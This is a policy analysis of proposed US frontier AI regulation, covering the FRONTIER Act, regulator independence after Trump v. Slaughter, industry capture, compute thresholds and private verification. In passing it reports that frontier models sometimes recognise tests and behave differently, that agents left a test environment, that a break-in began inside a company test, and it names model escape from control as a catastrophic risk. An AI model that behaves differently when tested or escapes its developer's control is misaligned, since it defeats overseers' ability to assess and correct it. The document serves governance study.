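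But the institute has no regulatory powers. It cannot delay a release or fine anyone, and developers choose whether to give it a model, when, and with how much access. Politico reported in April 2024 that several leading companies had not provided the pre-release access that the government thought it had secured. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, then repeatedly put off the bill. Warner suggested British safety protocols as a possible American template in Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*, but the British system depends on the companies' goodwill.

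The EU AI Office has the powers the British institute lacks. It had more than 125 staff in 2025. Under the EU AI Act, developers must tell the European Commission, the EU's executive, when a model reaches 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. They must then assess and reduce severe risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents, but they do not need approval before release.

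The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August. After demanding documents or testing a model, it can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the duties mainly concern models on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a company keeps for internal use.

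The AI Office also mixes promotion with safety, much as the AEC did. Some of its units work on safety and compliance, but others support AI research and innovation, so its headcount overstates how many people supervise frontier models. It must also recruit under the Commission's pay rules and procedures, which makes it harder to attract people AI companies want.

The experience of the two bodies suggests that it's easier to build expertise before enforcement begins than during it. The British institute had been testing for two years when the EU's duties for frontier models took effect, while the AI Office has had to hire testers and write guidance at the same time. The US could avoid some of that difficulty by moving CAISI's testers into Trahan's proposed Office of AI Security. If Congress keeps CAISI and the new office separate, two small offices in the same department will compete for the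 same few experts.

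## Keeping the regulator independent of the president and of industry

The president will be able to dismiss whoever runs a frontier AI regulator, wherever Congress puts it. Congress used to prevent this by law at dozens of agencies, but in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled out such protection for bodies that enforce rules against companies. A regulator that has to refuse favours to the president's friends or to the industry will therefore need other protections, most of which are weaker.

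### What independence was for

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to regulate the railways, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914. It wanted policy to stay fairly steady when a new president took office, and specialists to remain long enough to learn a complicated industry. It also worried that a president who controlled these bodies could use them to reward allies and punish opponents.

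The FTC shows how the usual design worked. It has five commissioners, with no more than three from one party. They serve seven-year terms that end in different years, so a new president cannot replace them all at once. Under the 1914 law, the president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The other features depend on this for-cause removal protection, because a president who can fire commissioners at will can cut short any term and dismiss everyone from the other party.

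The FTC was never completely independent of the president. Presidents chose its chair and influenced its budget, and its priorities changed from one administration to the next. But a commissioner could refuse a president's request and keep the job.

### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of misconduct. Slaughter sued, and on June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

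Chief Justice John Roberts began with the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to a single president. He reasoned that other officials who carry out the law are the president's assistants, and that the president cannot be responsible for assistants he cannot dismiss. Roberts relied heavily on the First Congress, which set up the first departments in 1789 on the understanding that the president could remove their heads. He also relied on a 1926 case in which the Court let a president fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent.

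Slaughter's best precedent was *Humphrey's Executor*, a unanimous 1935 decision that upheld the same FTC protection. The Court said then that the FTC exercised no part of the executive power. Roberts answered that the modern FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in federal court, all of which are executive work. The Court overruled what remained of the 1935 decision.

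Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, pointed out that impeachment is the only removal the Constitution mentions. She also pointed out that Congress, which creates the offices, had been limiting removals from commissions like this one for about 140 years with the cooperation of presidents. In her view, Congress may weigh accountability to the president against stability and impartiality. She noted that a president could already fire a commissioner who did the job badly.

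A frontier AI regulator would do the same kinds of work as the FTC, so a for-cause clause in its statute would almost certainly be struck down. Including one could also give the president control of powers that Congress meant for an independent body, because in earlier cases the Court removed the protection but left the agency's powers in place. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the ruling, warned that Congress would then probably need a veto-proof majority to take those powers back. Companies might also use the invalid clause to challenge the regulator's orders, a tactic that Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* (2026) predicts they will use against existing agencies. If Congress wants to try a for-cause clause, it should at least state which powers lapse if a court strikes the clause down.

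### The Federal Reserve and the open questions

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, a governor of the independent Federal Reserve, stay in her post during her lawsuit. Trump had tried to fire her over allegations of mortgage fraud from before she took office. He had not given her the evidence and the chance to respond that the law required. The Court did not decide whether he could eventually remove her.

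The Court decided that the Federal Reserve's protection is constitutional. Roberts traced it to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses kept largely out of presidential control so that politics would not corrupt the currency. Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* calls this history superficial and the Fed's exception detached from the Court's own theory. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, also saw serious tension between the two rulings.

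The Federal Reserve exception is unlikely to help an AI regulator. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), it is so far the only exception for high-level executive officers, and the Court may look for similar founding-era precedents when it considers other exceptions. Nobody has suggested a plausible founding-era precedent for testing software. Even the Federal Reserve's governors are protected only from removal, and Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter* notes that presidents have other ways to press the Federal Reserve for the policies they want.

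The Court left other questions open in *Slaughter*. Congress may create independent bodies to assist with its own work, and Roberts cited an earlier ruling that gathering information can count as such assistance. He did not decide whether judges of specialized courts such as the Tax Court can keep their protection. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) suggests that agencies in the legislative branch may also fall outside the rule. The head of the Copyright Office, which is part of the Library of Congress, is testing this by challenging her dismissal. The Court has let her stay in office in the meantime but said this was not a ruling on the merits.

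### Testing the remaining tools

Suppose the regulator, an office in the Commerce Department, has ordered a company to keep a model off the market until it repairs the safeguards against cyberattacks. The company's chief executive is a friend of the president, who calls the commerce secretary and asks to have the order withdrawn.

Senate confirmation does little at this point, because it can keep an unqualified ally out of the job but doesn't protect a stubborn official from being fired. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the secretary alone would appoint the under secretary for AI security. The power to appoint normally includes the power to dismiss, so the secretary could install a more compliant under secretary the same day. Trahan's revision, with a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary, would slow a permanent replacement, but an acting official, who could usually serve for up to 210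 days, could lift the order in a day.

**A duty to publish reasons** is more useful. The statute could require the secretary to explain publicly why the evidence behind the order no longer holds. Courts can overturn a decision that ignores the evidence or rests on a pretext. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked an earlier commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, from adding a citizenship question to the census because his stated reason looked contrived. Congress should give the power over orders to the secretary, not the president, because the main law on challenging agency decisions does not cover the president. Courts can review a decision only if someone sues, and the favoured company won't. A member of the public who fears a future cyberattack would struggle to show the concrete injury that courts require, but a rival that had spent money meeting the same standard would have a better chance.

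The secretary could avoid that lawsuit by leaving the order in place and not enforcing it, since courts seldom review a decision not to enforce. The statute can narrow this gap by setting deadlines, for example by requiring the regulator to retest the model within 30 days and publish the result. A court can then order an overdue test, but it generally cannot tell the regulator what to conclude, and the lawsuit may take longer than the model stays on the market.

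Congress could also make the order harder to lift than to issue. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists quorum and supermajority rules among the options that remain. If lifting an order took four votes on a five-member board, a president who fired the two members from the other party would leave too few people to lift it. But a company that had fixed its model might also have to wait for new members. Alternatively, the regulator could ask a federal judge to issue the order. The president could tell the government's lawyers to request its withdrawal, but the judge, whom he cannot fire, could refuse.

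**A fact-finding body in the legislative branch** could not keep the order in force. The Supreme Court held in 1986 that Congress cannot assign the execution of a law to an official it can remove, in that case the head of GAO. But the president cannot dismiss GAO's head, who serves a 15-year term. If GAO or a revived Office of Technology Assessment had its own right to the company's test results, it could report that the safeguards still failed on the day the secretary lifted the order. A purely investigative agency in the executive branch would be riskier. Sotomayor listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, among the bodies the ruling probably puts under presidential control.

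**State attorneys general** don't work for the president, so they are the strongest check in this case if Congress lets them enforce the federal standard. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let them opt in to receive certain reports and referrals, which would help them spot problems. Congress could model their power to sue on the federal children's online privacy law, which lets states sue a company unless the FTC is already suing it. An AI law should leave out that restriction, because a president could use it to protect a favored company by having the regulator file a weak case that blocks the states from suing. State officials have political motives too, and some would pursue a company because the president favored it.

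**Multi-year or fee-based funding** protects the regulator mainly from Congress. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is funded by the Federal Reserve rather than through yearly spending bills, and the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. But in February 2025 the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, declined to take the next instalment. Secure funding also would not have stopped the call about the order.

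**Inspectors general**, who investigate misconduct inside departments, could find out about the call and tell Congress, though probably months later. They are also easy to remove. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. A judge found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate the inspectors general who had sued.

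A determined president would probably get around any one of these tools. State enforcement combined with published test results looks hardest to defeat, because the president doesn't control state officials or, if the legislative branch runs the tests, the people who publish the results.

### The case for presidential control

Roberts defended the loss of independence, arguing that when one president is in charge, voters know whom to blame and can act on it. He added that officials the president cannot fire still face pressure, often from members of Congress, whose influence is harder for voters to see. He quoted Elena Kagan, one of the dissenters, who had made a similar point as a professor in 2001.

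This argument is serious in the case of frontier AI, because a regulator might have to choose between a risk of catastrophe and a large economic or military advantage. Many people would want someone they elected to make that choice. But the argument works only if voters can see what the president did, and they would not hear the call to the commerce secretary. Gorsuch also warned that a company out of favour with the president could face several agencies at once, because presidents now control many that used to be independent. A developer might then agree to a president's demands on one subject to avoid trouble on another.

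Canada keeps elected control over its central bank but requires that control to be used publicly. The finance minister can overrule the bank's governor on monetary policy, but only with a specific written directive that the government must publish. No minister has ever issued one. An American AI law could similarly let the president overrule the regulator about a named company through a signed, published order, with any secret details going to the relevant committees. That seems compatible with *Slaughter*, because the president would keep the final word, although the Court has not considered such a rule. Staff would also need a duty to record White House contacts about particular companies, because presidents would otherwise keep intervening privately by phone.

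Presidential control also makes it more important to put the main safety requirements in the statute. Gibson Dunn expects policy to swing more between administrations now that each president can replace agency leaders. A new president can have the regulator reinterpret a vague standard within weeks, but needs Congress to change a specific one.

### Influence from industry

Removal protection never did much to keep agencies independent of the companies they regulated. As Gorsuch pointed out, William Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case, had close ties to lumber businesses that an FTC investigation had embarrassed. The protection would have made him harder to remove.

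In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss define capture as regulation that an industry intentionally and repeatedly directs away from the public interest and towards its own. People often use the term more loosely, when they dislike a regulator's decisions. Carpenter and Moss ask anyone alleging capture for a defensible account of what the public interest required, evidence that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and evidence that the industry's efforts plausibly caused much of the change.

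The June 2026 executive order shows how demanding this standard is. Lobbying cut the government's testing period in the order from 90 days to 30, which is decent evidence that the policy changed in the industry's favour and that the industry helped change it. But a critic would still have to show that 90 days served the public better than 30, and that the cut was part of a repeated pattern. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, where regulation still helps but less than it should. Weak capture is a reason to repair a regulator rather than abolish it.

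The normal federal pay scale stops a little under $200,000 a year, while experienced researchers at the leading AI companies can earn several times that, much of it in shares. Congress already lets several financial regulators pay more than the normal scale, and an AI regulator needs at least the same freedom. Even with higher pay, recruits' shares would be a problem, because federal ethics law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own investments, and shares in a private company may be hard to sell. The regulator could help by arranging approved sales before people start, and by keeping anyone who still holds shares in a company from working on its models.

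**Later jobs.** Federal law stops former officials from representing a company before the government on specific matters they handled, but it usually lets them work for that company. Research on whether the prospect of such jobs makes officials lenient is mixed. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan et al., 2015) found that SEC lawyers who later joined firms defending clients against the agency had generally been tougher, perhaps because winning cases advertised their skill. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them.

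Frontier AI has only a few large employers, so an examiner could easily guess which one might offer them a job next. A lifetime ban on industry jobs would deter many of the people the regulator most needs. Banking's narrower rule would suit AI better. It bars a senior examiner who has recently been responsible for a bank from working for that bank for a year after leaving the regulator. Moving examiners between developers every year or two would also help, though the regulator would lose some knowledge of a company's systems with each move.

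**Fees.** Charging developers for their own supervision saves taxpayers money, but it can make a regulator afraid of losing the companies that pay it. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which supervised savings banks, was funded by fees from banks that could switch to another regulator. A Senate investigation found that one of them, Washington Mutual, had supplied up to 15 percent of the office's revenue before failing in 2008. Congress abolished the office two years later. Because there are so few frontier developers, each might pay an even larger share. Congress should set the fees by a formula in the statute, give developers no choice of regulator, and let the regulator keep a reserve in case a developer stops paying.

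Even honest, well-paid officials will tend to see risks as the companies do if all their evidence comes from the companies. Volkswagen, for example, misled car regulators with diesel software that recognized official laboratory tests and reduced emissions while they ran. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess pollution in 2014 by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. Frontier models can sometimes recognize tests too, even when nobody designed them to.

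An AI regulator therefore needs the right to run its own tests without notice on the versions of models that people use, and to read the original logs instead of a company's summary. It also needs access to models that companies keep for internal use, and it should not have to ask a company's permission for any of this. The outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face break-in were there at OpenAI's invitation and had no access to internal models.

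## Deciding whom the law covers, what it requires and how it stays current

A regulator can read a developer's logs and test its models without notice only if the law covers that developer. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, first defines the harm it aims to prevent, then sorts companies by the size of their models, their revenue and their spending on AI. The figure it uses for model size, the first of these criteria, is already out of date.

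### What counts as a catastrophe

The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- gives help that isn't publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
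- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- escapes the control of its developer or user

If an unsupervised AI agent attacked a hospital network and 60 patients died, the attack would meet the definition. A model that committed 3,000 separate frauds of $1 million each probably would not meet it, because no single incident would exceed $1 billion, even though the losses would total $3 billion. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and a fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

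Anthropic's draft bill uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion for its power to block a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The law firm adds that the incidents leading developers recently disclosed caused no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion. A regulator would therefore be judging the risk of a kind of harm that has not yet happened, so it matters more that the law gives it good information early.

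### Three tiers of duties

A company in a higher tier of the Act also has the duties of the tiers below. The Act counts revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliated companies.

| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model; reports of critical safety incidents |
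| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | A published safety framework; yearly registration; a yearly compliance audit; quarterly summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model. The report covers the model's intended uses and restrictions, the results of any assessments of catastrophic risk, and how far outsiders took part in them. The developer can redact trade secrets and security details, but it must explain why and send the regulator the full text. A small developer in the lowest tier could apparently comply with a report that contains no risk assessment, because the report has to include only assessments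 made under a company's safety framework, and companies in this tier don't need a framework.

In the middle tier, a company must follow the framework it publishes, so breaking its own safety promises violates federal law. The yearly audit checks whether the company followed its framework. Judging whether the framework is good enough is mostly the job of the licensed verifier, which only top-tier companies must hire, although the regulator would also set minimum contents for every company's framework. A middle-tier company must also register before it can train or run a frontier model, and a privately held company must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it.

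The sponsors wanted to leave startups alone. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said that tying coverage to AI spending lets smaller innovators focus on building, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). A post on the forum LessWrong, *Congress moves at tech pace*, puts the top tier at roughly five companies.

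The same post welcomes the end of what it calls the "Ilya loophole", presumably after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars before it had anything to sell. The June draft of the bill based duties on revenue alone, so a lab funded only by investors would have had none. The FRONTIER Act closes only part of this loophole. Such a lab would now have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but each higher tier requires both revenue and spending, so a lab that had spent $8 billion and earned nothing would need no framework or audit. Anthropic's own proposal of June 2026 avoids this gap because either revenue or spending is enough. According to Baker Botts, it would cover a developer of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion.

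### Two companies under the Act

A company that in the past 36 months had $400 million in revenue, spent $3 billion on AI and trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would be a frontier developer because of the model, and its revenue and spending would put it in the middle tier. It would stay there even if its spending rose to $12 billion, because its revenue would still be far below $5 billion. It would have until a year after the Act's passage or 90 days after it reached the tier, whichever was later, to publish its framework, register and hire an auditor. Ignoring one of the main duties could cost it up to $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year, which is nearly as much as its revenue for the past three years.

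A company with $60 billion in revenue and $40 billion in AI spending would owe no reports, framework or audit if its largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train. Its revenue and spending wouldn't matter because it would never have trained a frontier model as the Act defines one. The commerce secretary also couldn't use the Act's emergency power on its models.

The second company is fairly plausible. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, many of them far fewer. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Kaplan also wrote that some of these models had advanced the frontier.

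The Act would probably still cover Anthropic, because a single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer and the Act provides no way to lose that status. But the requirements for transparency reports and the framework apply only to models above the threshold, so they could leave out most of the models Anthropic sells, including some that were among the best in the world when they were released.

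### What is wrong with counting operations

Developers learn to get more from the same number of operations each year, so a fixed number becomes a less reliable measure of what a model can do. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, after two years a developer could match the performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 1.25 × 10^25.

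The Act's count of operations includes later rounds of training, so a company cannot get under the threshold by moving work there from the first run. But the definition of a frontier model does not clearly cover distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model can gain much of the larger one's ability, yet on a plain reading the larger model's operations would not count toward the small model's total. The Act does address distillation in its emergency orders, which would extend from one model to later models trained largely on its outputs, but the definition has no matching clause.

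Training compute still has advantages for lawmakers. A company can estimate it before training starts, and an auditor can check it against records of chip use. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute works best as a first filter, which picks out models for closer study but should not alone determine what a company must do about them. Sara Hooker is more doubtful in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Kaplan's figures support Hooker, since even a first filter is useful only if it catches the models that matter.

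### Other ways to draw the line

The bills in Congress differ in the threshold they choose and in how easily anyone can change it.

| Proposal | The line | How it can move |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations | A Commerce official can raise it |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill | More than 10^26 operations | The energy secretary proposes a new definition and Congress votes on it |
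| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | At least 10^25 operations | The new AI secretary adjusts it every year |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million in training compute and, for systems offered to others, at least $500 million in revenue from the system the year before | The cost test moves by itself with cloud prices |

The revenue test might leave out a new system when officials know least about it. As Broadband Breakfast describes the test, an operator must have earned $500 million from the system in the previous year, and a new system has earned nothing on the day it comes out. Much would depend on whether a new version of a model counts as the same system. The cost test also gets weaker over time, because $100 million buys more computing each year.

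**Pretraining loss.** OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed comparing developers by their models' pretraining loss, which is the error in predicting text after the first stage of training. A lower loss means a better model. Unlike a count of operations, this measure would account for efficiency. But it ignores everything that happens later in training, and companies' figures are hard to compare because they depend on the data and on how each model breaks up text, as the newsletter writer thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

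In Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of abilities that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137, while o3 had a higher loss, 0.902, but scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have caught GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, according to IT之家. Kaplan has a stake in this, since a shared limit on pretraining would also bind Anthropic, but the comparison rests partly on figures that OpenAI chose to publish.

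**Capability tests** come closest to measuring what the law is meant to regulate. The June 2026 executive order uses them for hacking. But a company doesn't know its model's test results until it has trained the model, so it can't tell in advance which duties it will have during training. Testers can also miss abilities that someone else finds a month later, and some models behave differently when they recognize a test. If a high score brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to test thoroughly. Kaplan proposes using several measures at once, including general benchmarks, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research.

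The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its abilities or reach are comparable. A similar power to designate models seems a good addition to the FRONTIER Act, provided that the regulator has to publish its reasons and the developer can contest them.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should cover large AI developers as organizations. They suggest annual spending on AI research and development as one trigger. They argue that many of the risks come from what a company does across all its models, such as how it protects its model weights, what it lets its systems do internally and whether managers act on warnings. The size of one model is a poor guide to any of these. Spending is also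 harder to reduce than the size of a training run, since a company must keep paying for chips and researchers to stay at the frontier.

This approach would cover the hypothetical company that spends $40 billion on AI but has trained no model with more than 10^26 operations. It would also fit the incidents of 2026 better than a rule about released models, because the break-in at Hugging Face began inside a company's own test. Its main weakness is that it would miss a small developer with a cheap but dangerous model, perhaps one distilled from a competitor's. A careless definition of AI spending could also cover a bank or a carmaker that spends heavily on AI but trains no general-purpose models.

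The FRONTIER Act already contains most of what an entity-based rule needs, because its upper tiers are based on revenue and spending. Congress could place companies that train general-purpose models in those tiers based on spending alone, and keep the compute test for smaller developers. The duties would then have to cover all of a company's leading models, whatever their size. Lori Trahan's November revision is a partial step toward such a rule. Lau and colleagues report that it would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop its own successors largely without people. This activity can be risky in a model of any size, so Congress should not limit the new duties to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

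### Keeping the law current

As *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out, the FRONTIER Act lets the official in charge raise its thresholds by rule but not lower them. This fits poorly with the Act's requirement that the thresholds cover the models posing catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold. If the official concluded that models at 5 × 10^25 operations had become dangerous, the official could only announce that no increase was warranted.

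The power to raise a threshold can be useful. In the late 1990s the US restricted exports of fast computers to many countries, and Congress made the president wait 180 days before raising the speed at which the restrictions applied. Ordinary machines soon reached that speed. Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 of 1999 as a personal computer that the government classed as a weapon. An outdated threshold could similarly cover small AI developers if training a model with 10^26 operations became cheap and the resulting models were harmless by the standards of the day.

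Developers also have reason to fear a regulator that can extend its own reach. Congress could address this by setting a minimum threshold in the statute, say 10^25 operations, and letting the regulator raise or lower the actual threshold above that minimum. Under the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, any new definition would need a joint resolution of Congress, according to Biometric Update. That would protect developers from a surprise, but it would make changing the number nearly as hard as passing a new law. The yearly adjustment in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, as described by The Standard, better suits how fast the technology changes.

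The Act keeps up with technology mainly through **scheduled reviews**. The official must review the rules on safety frameworks every year and the thresholds every two years, and must publish the decision on thresholds with reasons. A new threshold takes effect at least 180 days after the final rule. If the technology changed just after one review and the next rule took a year to write, three and a half years could pass before a new threshold took effect. By then, at Ho and colleagues' rate, the computing needed for the same performance would have fallen about 38-fold.

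That assumes the reviews happen on time, and other agencies have a poor record of doing this. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air quality standards every five years. The agency revised its standard for fine dust and soot in 1987 and did not finish the next review until 1997, after the American Lung Association sued and a court set a deadline. A 1980 law requires agencies to review rules that burden small businesses within ten years of issuing them, and many have done so inconsistently. In January 2021 the health department argued that its past reviews had been inadequate and issued a rule under which most of its regulations would expire unless it reviewed them. The next administration withdrew that rule before it took effect.

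The air quality case suggests that a review needs a fixed date, a published result and someone with the right to sue if the review is late. The FRONTIER Act has the first two but does not name anyone who could enforce the deadline. An outside group might struggle to show a court that a late review had injured it.

**Sunset clauses** end a law on a set date, so legislators must decide whether to renew it. Jacob Gersen argues for them in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). When legislators know little about a new risk, a temporary law lets them act now and decide again once they have better information. It may also be easier to pass, because opponents know they will get another chance to defeat it. The drawback is that supporters have to win approval again to keep the law in force.

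Regulators sometimes lose their authority by accident. Federal rules on security at high-risk chemical plants had an expiry date, and in July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend them. One senator's objection blocked a quick vote in the Senate, the programme lapsed, and government inspectors lost their authority to check the plants. Two years later Congress had still not restored it. A frontier AI law with an expiry date could easily lapse in the same way if legislators were occupied with other issues that year.

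The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date, which seems right for its reporting duties and emergency powers. A sunset clause suits the provisions that Congress is least sure of and can safely let lapse. Saxena reported that the June draft's limits on state laws would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. If they had expired, the states would have regained their authority and the public would still have had some protection.

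**Planned adaptation** involves more than scheduled reviews. Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen use the term in *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (2010) for programmes that deliberately produce new knowledge about a risk and then revise their rules in light of it. They looked for examples in American environmental, health and safety regulation and found only a few. Air quality regulation is one, despite its missed deadlines, because the law combines scheduled reviews with research and independent scientific advice. Aviation is another, because investigators study each serious accident and advise the regulator on what to change.

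The FRONTIER Act would produce a lot of information, but mostly about models above its threshold. An official deciding whether the threshold was too high would need to know about the models just below it. The public learned about those models in December 2026 because Kaplan decided to publish the figures. Congress could require every company that spends more than $1 billion on AI to report the training compute and main test results of its leading models, whatever their size. This would take the companies little work and would give each review data on models below the threshold.

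### Wording that will hold up in court

Writing the law in broad terms and leaving the difficult definitions to the regulator has been riskier since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). In that case the Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old practice under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. But Congress can still expressly give an agency the job of defining a term or filling in details. A court then asks whether the agency stayed within that power and properly explained its decision.

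The drafter should state in the law which terms the regulator may define. The FRONTIER Act does this for a "substantial modification" of a model, which triggers a new transparency report, but not for "loss of control" of a model, which triggers an incident report. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the Act's rulemaking authority as narrow, so a court probably wouldn't infer a power to define that term. If OpenAI and the regulator disagreed about whether agents that left a test environment were out of control, a judge would have to decide. A smaller flaw is that the clause on changing thresholds refers to the definitions by letter, although the bill numbers them. A court could probably work out what Congress meant, but the drafter should correct the references so that a company can't use the error to challenge the clause.

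Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic and political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress, so the doctrine matters most for the strongest powers. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to read a general clause of the Clean Air Act as permission to shift electricity generation away from coal. Halting the training of a leading AI model might well count as a power of this kind. The FRONTIER Act explicitly gives the commerce secretary that power, which covers development and internal use as well as release. An official who tried to halt training by setting very demanding minimum requirements for safety frameworks would have a much weaker legal case. The law should be equally explicit about any power to lower the compute threshold or to designate models below it.

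Congress must also give an agency some principle to guide its choices. The Court applied this requirement leniently in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), and the Act's criteria for setting thresholds would probably meet it.

A regulator may not be able to impose fines without going to court. *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use its in-house judges to fine someone for fraud, because the defendant had a right to a jury. How far the ruling reaches beyond fraud is less clear. The FRONTIER Act avoids the question by requiring the US attorney general, or a state attorney general who has opted in, to sue to collect a penalty. This is legally safer but slower, and the federal office that knows most about a violation could not bring the case itself. Congress could let the regulator file its own lawsuits for fines. It could also let the regulator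 order a company to submit a late report or complete a missing audit without going to court first, since *Jarkesy* concerned money penalties.

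## Setting up outside verification: who pays, who appoints, who checks

The FRONTIER Act leaves its hardest judgement, whether a leading developer's safeguards are good enough, to a private body that the developer hires. The Commerce Department would license these bodies, which the Act calls independent verification organizations (IVOs). Illinois will also require yearly outside audits from 2028. Factories and listed companies have had similar arrangements for decades, and their experience suggests that a checker's honesty depends heavily on who chooses it, who pays it and whether anyone repeats its work.

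### Why governments turn to private verifiers

A government agency hires slowly and can take a year to change a rule. In notes on the June draft, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) argued that private verifiers are inherently more agile and can use the same technology as the companies they assess.

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that a government set a target, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve it. Each company must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The regulators compete by finding cheaper and better methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients miss the target. Officials then need to be good at measuring results, but they don't have to write detailed technical rules.

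Companies may choose the most lenient verifier. The threat of losing its licence should discourage a verifier from being lenient, but this works much better for common accidents such as car crashes, which a government can count, than for rare catastrophes. If a verifier's clients go five years without a catastrophe, the verifier may have been rigorous or just lucky.

Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han studied the incentives with a game theory model in *Both Eyes Open* (2023). They warn against rewarding private regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour, because companies would adapt to how hard the regulators look, and the regulators would then have little reason to invest in better methods. They recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the reward when they miss something they should have found. But the government then needs some way to discover what the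 regulators missed.

Fathom, a nonprofit that has promoted independent verification to legislators around the country, is the bill's most enthusiastic supporter. Fathom (2026) argues that any fixed set of rules would soon become outdated, and praises the bill for setting one public standard while letting competing verifiers improve their methods. The standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

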